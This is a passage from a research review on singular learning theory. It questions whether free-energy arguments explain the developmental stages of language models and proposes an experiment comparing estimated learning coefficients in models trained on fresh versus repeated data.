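None of these works shows that the free energy formula explains the stages of a language model. Hoogland and colleagues justify their choice of stage boundaries by analogy with the posterior's transitions. They call their findings suggestive and say that establishing a causal link would require progress in relating Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent. Hitchcock and colleagues go further and treat the region around each checkpoint as a local Bayesian model. Their retraining experiment supports one consequence of that view but does not test whether the distribution of training runs matches the posterior.

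### A test of transfer

One could test directly whether results for a fixed dataset carry over to one-pass training by training two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on fresh data and one on repeated data, then estimating λ for both on the same held-out set.

The 3-million-parameter model would suit this test. One group of runs would train on 5 million sequences once, as in the original. A second group would train on 500,000 sequences ten times, and a third on 50,000 sequences a hundred times. All runs would use the same optimizer, batch size and learning rate. The second and third groups would finish their first pass at steps 5,000 and 500, long before the induction stage began in the original run.

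If the number of steps controls the stages, all three groups should enter each stage at about the same step, at least until overfitting sets in. If the number of distinct examples controls them, each repeated run should stall near the stage the fresh runs had reached when it finished its first pass. The result could also fall in between, for example if ten passes work almost as well as fresh data but a hundred do not.

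The common held-out set matters because a network can be near a minimum of the loss on its repeated training text while still on a steep slope of the population loss. A second estimate on the repeated text would show how much the estimates from the two losses differ. Every estimate in a comparison should use the same sampler settings, and repeating the comparison over a range of nβ and γ would show whether any difference between the groups depends on those settings. Measuring the Hessian trace at the same checkpoints would show whether λ̂ adds any information beyond ordinary curvature.

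The test would take little compute. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on specialized processors (TPUs) to train each additional model and about 2 hours to estimate its λ̂ curve. At that rate, five seeds in each of the three groups would take about 53 hours, not counting the sweep over settings (own calculation).

No study described here compares learning coefficients between language models trained on fresh text and those trained on repeated text. Chai and Xiong trained matched language models on each kind of text, but they compared losses rather than learning coefficients. Nakkiran and colleagues made a similar comparison for image classifiers. Hoogland and colleagues measured λ̂ on separate text, but only for models trained on fresh data.

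The Pythia models could provide a rough first test without any new training. Their developers trained two models of each size, each on about 300 billion tokens. One made slightly less than a full pass over the Pile, and the other made about one and a half passes over a copy with duplicates removed. Any difference in λ̂ between the two would be hard to attribute to reusing data alone, because removing duplicates also changes the mix of text.
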